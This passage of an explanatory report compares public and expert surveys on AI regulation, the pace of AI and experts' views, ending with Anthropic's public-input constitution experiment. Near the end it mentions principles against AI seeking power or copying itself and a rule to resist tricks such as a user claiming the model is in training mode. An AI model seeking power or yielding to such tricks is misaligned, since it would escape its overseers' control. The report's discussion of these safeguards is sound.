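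Trust in governments to regulate AI varies far more across countries than support for regulation does. Stanford HAI reports that 54% of people on average trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country in that comparison. Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians, 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks did. The American figure may be higher in Pew's poll because some Americans trust "the U.S.", which includes courts and states, more than they trust "the government".

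Low demand for new AI rules is hard to interpret where people trust the existing ones. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more accepting of AI than people in advanced ones, and more likely to consider existing regulation and safeguards adequate. People who believe their government already regulates AI well have little reason to ask for more, but they may care as much about safety as Britons who want new laws, and might demand them just as strongly after a scandal.

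Trust may also result partly from optimism about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In China and other countries where criticising the government can be risky, some people may hide their distrust from pollsters.

### Where pollsters have asked about pace

Polls in at least three countries (the United States, Britain and Australia) have asked directly about the pace of AI, which the results above do not measure. In December 2025, 65% of British adults said AI was developing too fast and 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to *UK Compass*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion.Au and its partner CPS Insights that uses YouGov data. A month later, 63% of Australians said the introduction of AI was moving too fast and 30% said the pace was about right. In American polls in 2026,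 between 63% and 71% said AI was moving too fast.

The three countries agree closely, but all are English-speaking and Ipsos counts them among the anxious ones. Their results can't be generalized to Spain or Germany, let alone India or Indonesia.

The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults by the firm Talbot Mills. The campaign wants firmer rules, but it published enough detail to show how much the result depends on the options offered. Given three choices, 36% of Australians wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, 53% wanted a balance between protection and innovation, and about 5% wanted minimal rules. The pollsters then asked the middle group which way they leaned. Including these leanings raised support for strict rules to 69% and for minimal rules to 22%. Either 36% or 69% could be reported as support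 for strict rules, but the larger figure includes many people whose first choice was a balance.

The survey also shows that views on pace and regulation can move separately. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the share of Australians choosing strict rules from the three options rose from 28% to 36%, while the share saying AI was moving "too fast" barely changed, from 64% to 63%.

In Australia, answers differed sharply between people who used AI tools and those who did not, as pessimism did in the United States. Among non-users, 80% said "too fast" and 11% said "about right". Among users, a narrow majority of 52% still said "too fast", while 42% said "about right".

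### Britain in more detail

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. It found that 66% thought AI companies should be closely regulated to minimise unintended harm, even if that slowed development and innovation. Another 13% said companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that risked unintended harm, and 21% did not know.

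The university also surveyed employers, and 66% of them chose regulation too. Another 29% chose free development, and only 5% did not know, a far smaller share than among the public. Among people who picked a side, 84% of the public and 69% of employers wanted close regulation.

Two directors at King's College London drew different conclusions from the survey reported in the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Elena Simperl, who directs the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute, says the public's instinct is to move more carefully.

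Simperl is right that the 66% is not a request to slow down, but another question in the survey came closer to one. Just over half said that the country should protect jobs and working conditions even if that meant slower AI adoption and weaker economic growth, while 22% preferred to encourage adoption. Together with the 65% in *UK Compass* who called development too fast, this fits Duffy's reading better than Simperl's, because it suggests that many Britons do want a slower pace, at least where their work is concerned.

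In late 2024 the research organisation NatCen carried out the most carefully sampled British survey, interviewing 3,513 adults from a probability panel for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The main result, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), is that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

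NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the same 72% as support for laws regulating AI, and *UK Compass* also treats it as support for regulation. The figure is good evidence that Britons find rules reassuring, but it doesn't show that 72% want new laws or a slower pace. A person who feels safer with AI may want more of it, sooner.

The survey has better evidence of a wish for precaution. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. They could still do so only after someone had identified the risk, whereas full precaution would require the company to show that the product was safe before launch. Imogen Parker, who works at the institute, argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) for this stronger version, that AI should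 be "safe before sale". The institute has long pressed for binding rules. In a later poll by the institute, 89% supported an independent regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, but such a regulator could be strict or lenient.

British caution also weakens when the question gives a reason for speed or names a particular benefit. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) describes a poll by a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. In that poll, 43% favoured moving responsibly at the expense of speed, 39% favoured moving fast to stay at the frontier, and 56% wanted policymakers to be cautious about making new laws, for fear of unintended consequences. The question linked speed to "staying at the frontier", whereas the King's College London question linked it to "unintended harm". This difference in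 wording probably explains much of the gap between a four-point lead for caution in the first poll and a 53-point lead in the second. In *UK Compass*, the public split by only seven points on whether the health service should share patient data with technology companies to improve care.

Some of the difference may also reflect a change of opinion since 2024. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), found that the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed barely moved, from 38% to 36%, so most of the new sceptics seem to have been undecided before. In Pew's American surveys, by contrast, concern has been flat since 2023.

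Like Americans, Britons want their government to regulate AI but do not trust it to do so effectively. In *UK Compass*, 85% said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe, and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Half of those in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey said current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values.

### Whom the samples leave out

How pollsters recruit respondents matters more in international surveys than in American or British ones, because internet access and familiarity with AI vary widely between countries.

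| Survey | Countries | People and method | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | 28,333 adults outside the US: phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, mostly online probability panel in Australia; separate US probability panel | Concern and excitement; trust in regulators | Poushter and colleagues |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | 32 | 23,216 adults in the 2025 edition, which covered 30 countries | Nervousness and excitement; benefits and drawbacks | Ipsos; Stanford HAI |
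| Public First, June 2026 | 15 | More than 18,000 people | Top concerns; effect of AI on society | Zhang and Johnson |
| Melbourne/KPMG, 2025 | 47 | 48,340 people, online | Trust, use, adequacy of safeguards | Stanford HAI; Melbourne Business School |
| YouGov, late 2025 | 12 | Almost 25,000 people from YouGov's panel | Regulation against free development | English and colleagues |
| Google/Ipsos, autumn 2025 | 21 | Roughly 21,000 adults, online | Innovation against regulation | Ipsos; Stanford HAI |
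| AlgoSoc, April 2025 | 6 | 6,961 people aged 18 to 70, online | Agreement with statements on regulation | AlgoSoc |

India shows how much survey method can matter. Pew interviewed people face to face, and only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard or read even a little about AI. About a quarter gave no answer on whether it made them concerned or excited. In the Melbourne online survey, over 80% of Indian employees said they regularly used AI at work. The gap seems large even allowing for the fact that employees are only part of the adult population. India's low level of concern in Pew's data partly reflects people who have no opinion of AI, while its enthusiasm in online surveys comes largely from people who already use it.

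Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries persisted after they controlled for age and education, so younger and better-educated online samples alone can't explain them. But a graduate in Lagos who joins a survey panel may still be keener on technology than a graduate of the same age in a small town who does not.

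Online samples probably overstate optimism in poorer countries. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education were generally more concerned. Indonesia was among the most excited countries in the Ipsos survey, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews 32% of Indonesians were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited. The questions differed too, so the samples may not explain the whole gap.

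Differences in language and answering habits also make countries hard to compare. "Nervous" and "concerned" have no exact equivalents in many languages, and people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, so a country where people agree readily would score high on both. Pew's single question avoids this but offers a middle answer, which 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese chose, compared with 38% of Americans. Some of them may have been torn, while others may habitually avoid the ends of a scale. Changes within one country over time are safer to interpret than a ten-point gap between two countries.

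### Whose caution would count

There is no known worldwide majority for slowing AI down. In most countries with good samples, more people are worried than excited, but many have mixed feelings. Majorities in a dozen mostly wealthy countries would accept some delay in return for effective rules. These surveys have no data on attitudes to the pace of AI development in China, India, Indonesia or Nigeria. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents showed no clear preference for safety over innovation.

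Countries can set many AI rules on their own. Britain can make companies label AI products even if Indonesia decides not to. But a limit on how fast companies may build the most capable models would affect everyone, because when a company in California delays a model, people in Lagos also get it later.

One way to set such a limit would be to count every person equally. India's opinion would then outweigh that of the worried Western public, because India has more people than the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia combined. Yet fewer than half of Indian adults told Pew they had heard even a little about AI. Counting countries equally would give Greece the same weight as India, and on Pew's figures neither concern nor excitement would have a majority.

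Another approach would give the most cautious countries something like a veto. Its supporters could argue that a dangerous system might harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that a disaster, unlike a delay, might be irreversible. But delay also harms people who did not agree to it. Zhang and Johnson link optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity, and a Nigerian patient who dies waiting for a better diagnostic tool is harmed permanently. Which argument is stronger depends mainly on how likely a permanent, worldwide disaster is, and opinion polls cannot settle that.

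In practice, governments with power over the developers will decide how much caution to require, and several of the leading developers are American. A cautious voter in Ohio can help elect the people who regulate OpenAI, but a cautious voter in Athens or a hopeful one in Lagos has much less influence over the company.

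## The public and AI experts asked similar questions

Public caution would carry less weight if AI experts thought it was misplaced. Several teams have checked by asking experts and ordinary adults the same or nearly the same questions. Pew Research Center made the best-known comparison, surveying 5,410 American adults from its probability panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between mid-August and the end of October.

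The experts were far more hopeful. Some 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was even wider for questions about personal benefit and work, but almost disappeared for several specific harms.

| Pew, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
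| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
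| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were more hopeful than the public partly because most of them were men. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. Giving men and women equal weight would lower the experts' figure to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's. Even female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

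### Shared worries, different hopes

A team at University College London (UCL) found a similar pattern when it compared AI researchers with the British public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository. In the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 such people, picked at random, and 7.6% responded. The team took several of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public so that it could compare the answers.

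Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 57% and 28% of the British public. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* breaks the 87% down into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw the two as roughly equal. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Fewer than 1% of researchers said they did not think it could, compared with 36% of the public.

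The two groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed only on the fourth, which was worse customer service for the public and reduced social contact for researchers. Pew's figures for inaccurate information and bias suggest that both groups worry equally about some harms, which matching rankings alone don't prove. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but the UCL team found that researchers based in Britain did not answer substantially differently.

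The UCL team also asked researchers to name, in their own words, their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first, with 11% of the 3,718 answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, presents them in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a corrective to media hype about extinction. She adds that the share naming extinction was about the same in universities and industry, and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

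A person can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster and still be more worried by the fake videos already in circulation, so the answers don't show that researchers think a catastrophe is very unlikely. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for probabilities in a 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. That is a fair reason to doubt that the forecasts are accurate, but they still show that many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

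Hope and worry often go together among researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought AI that could outdo humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, found a similar mixture. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with a sample of the public, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits, as did 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public, while 10% of scientists and 25% of the public were sceptical. Most of the rest fell into a group that the study calls ambiguous, which was the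 largest group among the public, at 46%.

So the typical scientist in that study did not dismiss AI's dangers. The two groups that saw large benefits, with or without large risks, made up 61.5% of scientists and 25.6% of the public. This gap is close to the one Pew found in expectations of AI's effect on the country.

Two newer surveys show a gap in the same direction but of different sizes. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 83% of their public respondents and 46% of AI practitioners thought AI's present impact on society was negative, and that both groups were concerned about similar areas. But they surveyed only 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people answer each other's surveys, so the percentages can't be generalized far beyond these respondents.

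The other comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, and to members of the public. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' figure almost matches Pew's from 2024, but the public's is 25 points higher than Pew's.

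Differences in wording may explain some of the gap between LEAP's result and Pew's. The people in LEAP's public group are also probably more interested in AI than most, since they agreed to answer long questionnaires about it. A sharp rise in public optimism is a less likely explanation, because even among the frequent AI users in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, only 29% expected a positive impact on the country. Pew's figure of 17% is the better guide to American adults in general. LEAP's result does suggest that the gap with experts is much smaller among people who follow AI, though it doesn't explain why.

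### The speed researchers prefer

None of these results settles which speed experts want, but Grace and colleagues asked about this in their 2023 survey. Their full results separate mild preferences from strong ones. The last column is a running total of the shares, from the slowest answer to the fastest.

| Rate of global AI progress that would make researchers most optimistic | Share | Running total |
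|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 84.4% |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 100.0% |

Among researchers, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress. Those who wanted faster progress tended to want a bigger change. About 4 in 10 of them chose "much faster", while only about 1 in 7 of those who wanted slower progress chose "much slower".

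The median AI researcher in 2023 preferred the current speed of progress, while the median American adult in September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast. Among the researchers, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 61.6% wanted either slower progress or the current speed, so the middle answer, ordered from slowest to fastest, was the current speed. In the AP-NORC poll of American adults, 64% said "too fast", a majority large enough to include the median respondent.

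The two questions differ in ways that could widen or narrow this gap. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that rivals will carry on if one project slows down. AP-NORC asked only about the United States and did not include this assumption. This difference made it easier for researchers than for the public to favour a slower pace, yet only about a third of researchers did.

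Another difference has the opposite effect. Researchers had to say what would be best for humanity's future, while the AP-NORC question let people think of their own lives. A translator could believe faster AI would be good for humanity because it might cure diseases, but tell a pollster AI is moving too fast because she has lost half her clients. In the researchers' survey, she would count as wanting faster AI.

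The three years between the surveys matter most. A researcher who was happy with the "current speed" in 2023 might find the speed of 2026 alarming. For the median researcher to want slower progress, another 15.3% of the sample would have had to start wanting it, equal to nearly 6 in 10 of those who chose the current speed. Such a shift is possible, but none of the surveys discussed here has repeated the question since.

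In the UCL survey from the summer of 2024, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. That leaves about 3 in 10 who took neither side. The result looks more cautious than the one from AI Impacts, but the statement was also more extreme. Someone who likes the current speed could easily disagree that AI should go as fast as possible. Read that way, neither survey shows a majority of researchers in favor of speeding up or slowing down.

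O'Donovan and colleagues found that about half of researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is inevitable. These researchers were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps they see no point in delaying what will come anyway, or perhaps enthusiasm for the technology leads to both opinions. Speed accounted for only 1.6% of answers to the open question about worries, and the opposite fear, that progress might stall, accounted for 1.0%.

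### Agreement on regulation, up to a point

Experts' and the public's views are closest on regulation. Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Pew researcher Giancarlo Pasquini reports that 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more about too little regulation. Majorities of both groups, 62% of the public and 53% of experts, also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

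Pew Research Center found that 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Six in ten experts at universities lacked this confidence, compared with 39% of those at companies. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so those at companies were not simply more trusting in general.

This split has several possible explanations. People who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. Company staff may know of safety work that outsiders never see. Their salaries, and sometimes shares, also depend on the companies doing well, which gives them a reason to think well of their employers. Pew's data can't separate these explanations. But technical knowledge alone does not determine what an expert thinks of the companies, and nearly 4 in 10 company experts shared the public's doubts.

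Pew's results also show only loose agreement on regulation, because Pew asked only whether people worried more that it would go too far or not far enough. A researcher who wants a short reporting rule and a voter who wants a licensing agency could both answer "not far enough". Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and the two groups' answers differed.

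In May 2024, 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults answered the same questions about AI systems that could feel and perceive the world from their own point of view, as people do when they see a colour or feel pain. The adults came from an opt-in website and were matched to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person saw a random half of the policy statements, one of which was that developers should never choose to build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed with that statement and 31% disagreed, while 17% of researchers agreed and 59% disagreed.

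Most of the public (85%) and most researchers (68%) wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. They differed on when governments should regulate. Two-thirds of the public (66%) wanted regulation immediately, while researchers split evenly, with 41% in favour and 40% opposed. Yet more researchers (78%) than members of the public (70%) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems. Many researchers seem to accept that rules will be needed but think it is too early to write them.

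Waiting for a problem to appear before making rules for it is the opposite of precaution. The result may not apply to ordinary AI, since people had probably thought little about machines with feelings, and the statement about safeguards did not specify the risks. But it gives a reason to doubt that 58% and 56% reflect the same opinion. Pew's question would not have revealed a disagreement about when to act.

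In the public survey, 31% agreed that the government should ban such systems outright, and 41% disagreed. Some people evidently thought that companies should not build them but did not want a legal ban.

### The deficit model

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, concludes that AI researchers tend to think the public worries about AI because it does not understand the technology. Scholars who study science and society call this way of explaining public worry about a technology the deficit model. It holds that the worry would fade with education.

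The AI Impacts survey supports that conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% said almost entirely (11%) or to a large extent (44%), while about 16% said not much or hardly at all. The question didn't define "people", so some researchers may have had journalists or colleagues in mind. In UCL's open question, 5.4% of researchers (about 200) named poor public understanding as their greatest worry about AI, and 0.1% (about four) named the lack of public involvement in decisions about AI.

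Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are the best placed to understand them. So company researchers do not have a lower opinion of what the public knows. Believing that people do not understand a risk is also not enough to conclude that they worry too much, because they may just as easily worry too little.

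Some evidence supports the deficit model. The 36% of Britons who saw no possible benefit from AI disagreed with almost everyone who works on it, and a few examples from medicine might change some of their minds. In focus groups on military AI run by researchers from two British universities and a government laboratory, people's assumptions came mostly from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media, according to Communications of the ACM. In both America and Australia, people who use AI are less pessimistic about it, which fits the idea that familiarity reassures people but fits other explanations equally well.

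The model doesn't explain public caution in general very well, though. If ignorance caused the worry, we would expect the public to fear different things from the experts, or the same things much more. But the two groups chose the same three harms in the UCL survey, and in Pew's survey experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information.

On some questions, the public also expects less change from AI than experts do. Pew found that 62% of experts, but only 33% of the public, thought AI would leave fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years. LEAP asked its panellists when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was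 a system that could handle three-hour tasks. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

People therefore say AI is moving too fast, even though they expect slower progress than experts do. Their caution can't come from overestimating how quickly AI is improving. If education brought their forecasts in line with the experts', they would expect more change, sooner. That might make them more worried about jobs or more hopeful about medicine, but these surveys don't show which.

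Knowledge of how organisations already use AI could have a similar effect. In the British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 61% had heard of systems like ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the study, told Communications of the ACM that people have nuanced views that don't depend on the technical details. A woman whose disability payments stop after a computer flags her file can have a sound opinion about whether she should be able to appeal without knowing how developers trained the software.

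Dreksler and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether different forecasts explain the disagreement over policy, because they measured both in the same people. Researchers and the public gave similar median forecasts for when AI would have experiences of its own, with no statistically significant difference, but they disagreed about whether companies should build such AI. Differences in forecasts therefore explain little of the disagreement over policy. The groups did differ in how dangerous they thought such systems were, with 59% of the public agreeing that they were dangerous, against 46% of researchers.

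The deficit model still shapes what people in the field recommend. Loakman and Lin conclude from their survey that the public needs to be better informed about AI. They also ask practitioners to talk more with people outside the industry, which a pure deficit model would not require.

### When to involve the public

Researchers' views of the public affect when they would let it take part. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that AI researchers want the public involved downstream, once the work exists and the remaining questions are about how to use it, and not upstream, while people are still deciding what to research and build.

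This preference makes sense if the problem is that the public lacks knowledge. People can try a finished product and report what is wrong with it, but they can't say much about the merits of a training method. Researchers elsewhere are wary of consulting the public so late. According to a University of Bath blog, a team that waits until its research is funded to consult people often cannot make the changes they ask for, and may lose their trust as a result.

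By the time a company asks people how a new model should behave, it has decided when to build the model and often when to release it. People can then ask for a warmer tone or a clearer warning, but a request to wait comes too late to have much effect. Organisers who consult the public only at this stage will therefore hear little about speed, even when most people think AI is moving too fast, and may wrongly conclude that nobody minds.

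Many researchers want a check on developers, even though they do not look to the public to provide it early on. In the UCL survey, most thought technology companies played too large a part in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images.

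### Who answered, and when

Low response rates weaken all the surveys that recruited researchers by email. Dreksler and colleagues heard from 6.2% of the researchers they reached, the UCL team from 7.6%, Bao and colleagues from 8% and AI Impacts from 15%. If people with strong views are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how divided the field is. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggests that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she did, while junior researchers who want to be heard reply. She also points out that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences.

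Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, and that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. This partly answers Mitchell's first point, at least for that question. It doesn't rule out a difference in attitude between people of the same age and rank who replied and those who didn't. Dreksler and colleagues reduced the problem by paying each researcher the equivalent of $50 and by saying in the invitation only that the survey was about AI.

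These surveys provide little information about the views of staff at the companies that build the most capable models. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the remaining 23% included government employees as well as everyone in industry. Pew reported the views of company experts as one group, which would put an engineer at OpenAI in the same category as a consultant who helps shops use chatbots. Dreksler and colleagues call for future surveys of researchers who develop frontier systems. For now, the main indication of what these employees think about pace is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July 2026, but its signatories aren't a random sample.

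Another problem is that all the comparisons except LEAP and the small survey by Loakman and Lin date from 2023 or 2024. Tech Brew notes that the UCL team finished before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Experts' expectations have changed since. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts who now expect more from AI might want it sooner or might want more time to prepare, and LEAP did not report which.

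### How a gap in hope becomes a gap in pace

Experts and the public differ most clearly on the benefits they expect from AI and how fast they want it to develop. They are much closer on which harms matter and on whether the government is likely to regulate too little. Their expectations may explain their preferences about speed, because people who expect little from AI have less to lose from delay.

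Suppose a year's delay would lower the probability of a serious accident by *p*, the accident would do harm *H*, and the delay would forgo benefits worth *B*. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. Two people can agree about *p* and *H* and still disagree about waiting because they value the benefits differently. A medical researcher who expects AI to speed up the search for new drugs puts *B* very high. A bus driver who expects AI to bring her nothing except a less secure job puts it near zero, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a year's delay to her, though she may be no more frightened than the researcher and no worse informed about the danger.

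Experts and the public may also both be right about their own prospects. Pew found that 76% of experts and 24% of the public expect AI to benefit them personally, and demand for AI does raise the pay of people who can build it. But when asked about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected it to be positive. Unless the two groups mean different things by a positive effect, at least one of them is misjudging it. The experts know more about what the technology could do, but a computer science degree gives them no special insight into employers, taxes and public services, which also affect whether the benefits reach someone like a bus driver.

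## What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public, and what they did with the answers

Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about 1,000 people how AI models should behave, and each published an account of what it did with the answers. Neither asked whether to build stronger models or how quickly, so the results show how people wanted a chatbot to reply but little about what they thought of the pace of AI development. Anthropic came closer to asking about pace in a much larger survey at the end of 2025.

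### How 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In this training, a second model compares two replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and Claude learns to write replies like the ones it picks. In 2023 the list had 58 principles, chosen by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that developers had an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values, and describes an experiment that let other people write the list.

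Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in earlier trials without this filter had sent in confused or off-topic statements. The filter may have biased the sample, since people who follow AI may be more hopeful about it than others. The researchers expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but the filter required more than that.

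The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

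Polis sorts voters into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The team scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Huang and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The team arrived at this cutoff by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the public's highest-scoring statements until they also contained 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes anything that divides people, such as whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

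The team then merged statements with the same meaning and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles.

### How cautious the public's rules were

About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists in full, so anyone can compare how cautious they are. The table gives the clearest differences. Sorting the principles takes some judgement because many are vague.

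| Compared with Anthropic's list | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | Resist tricks, such as a user claiming that the model is in training mode | No equivalent |
| More cautious | Give no advice on how to carry out unlawful acts | Avoid encouraging or supporting illegal behaviour |
| More cautious | Discourage self-harm and never show how to do it | No specific rule |
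| More cautious | Give no information without high confidence that it is valid | Avoid inaccurate content |
| Less cautious | Go along with the conversation "without filter" | Prefer the most harmless reply |
| Less cautious | No rule on professional advice | Avoid medical advice and anything that looks like specific legal or financial advice |
| Neither | Be balanced, creative and accessible to people with disabilities | No close equivalent |

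The public was therefore somewhat stricter than Anthropic about misuse and more relaxed about everyday advice. Voters could also have backed much looser rules. The organisers' starting statements included one that the AI should protect free speech even when content might be harmful, and another that it should obey the user. Neither reached the final list, nor did a more cautious statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice.

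Anthropic's list is far more detailed about dangers from AI itself. Its last 15 principles deal mostly with threats to humanity and with an AI's motives and sense of self, including any desire for power or for copying itself. The public's list has only a few such principles, such as that the AI should not try to rule humans or threaten humanity. These have similar aims to Anthropic's but give less guidance to a developer worried about a model that quietly seeks more power.

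Only the "without filter" principle could plausibly have weakened protection against serious harm, and only if training had made a model follow it literally. It was one of 75 principles, and several others conflicted with it. Neither list mentions weapons or hacking, so the experiment did not show what the public would allow in the most dangerous cases.

### How the public's model performed

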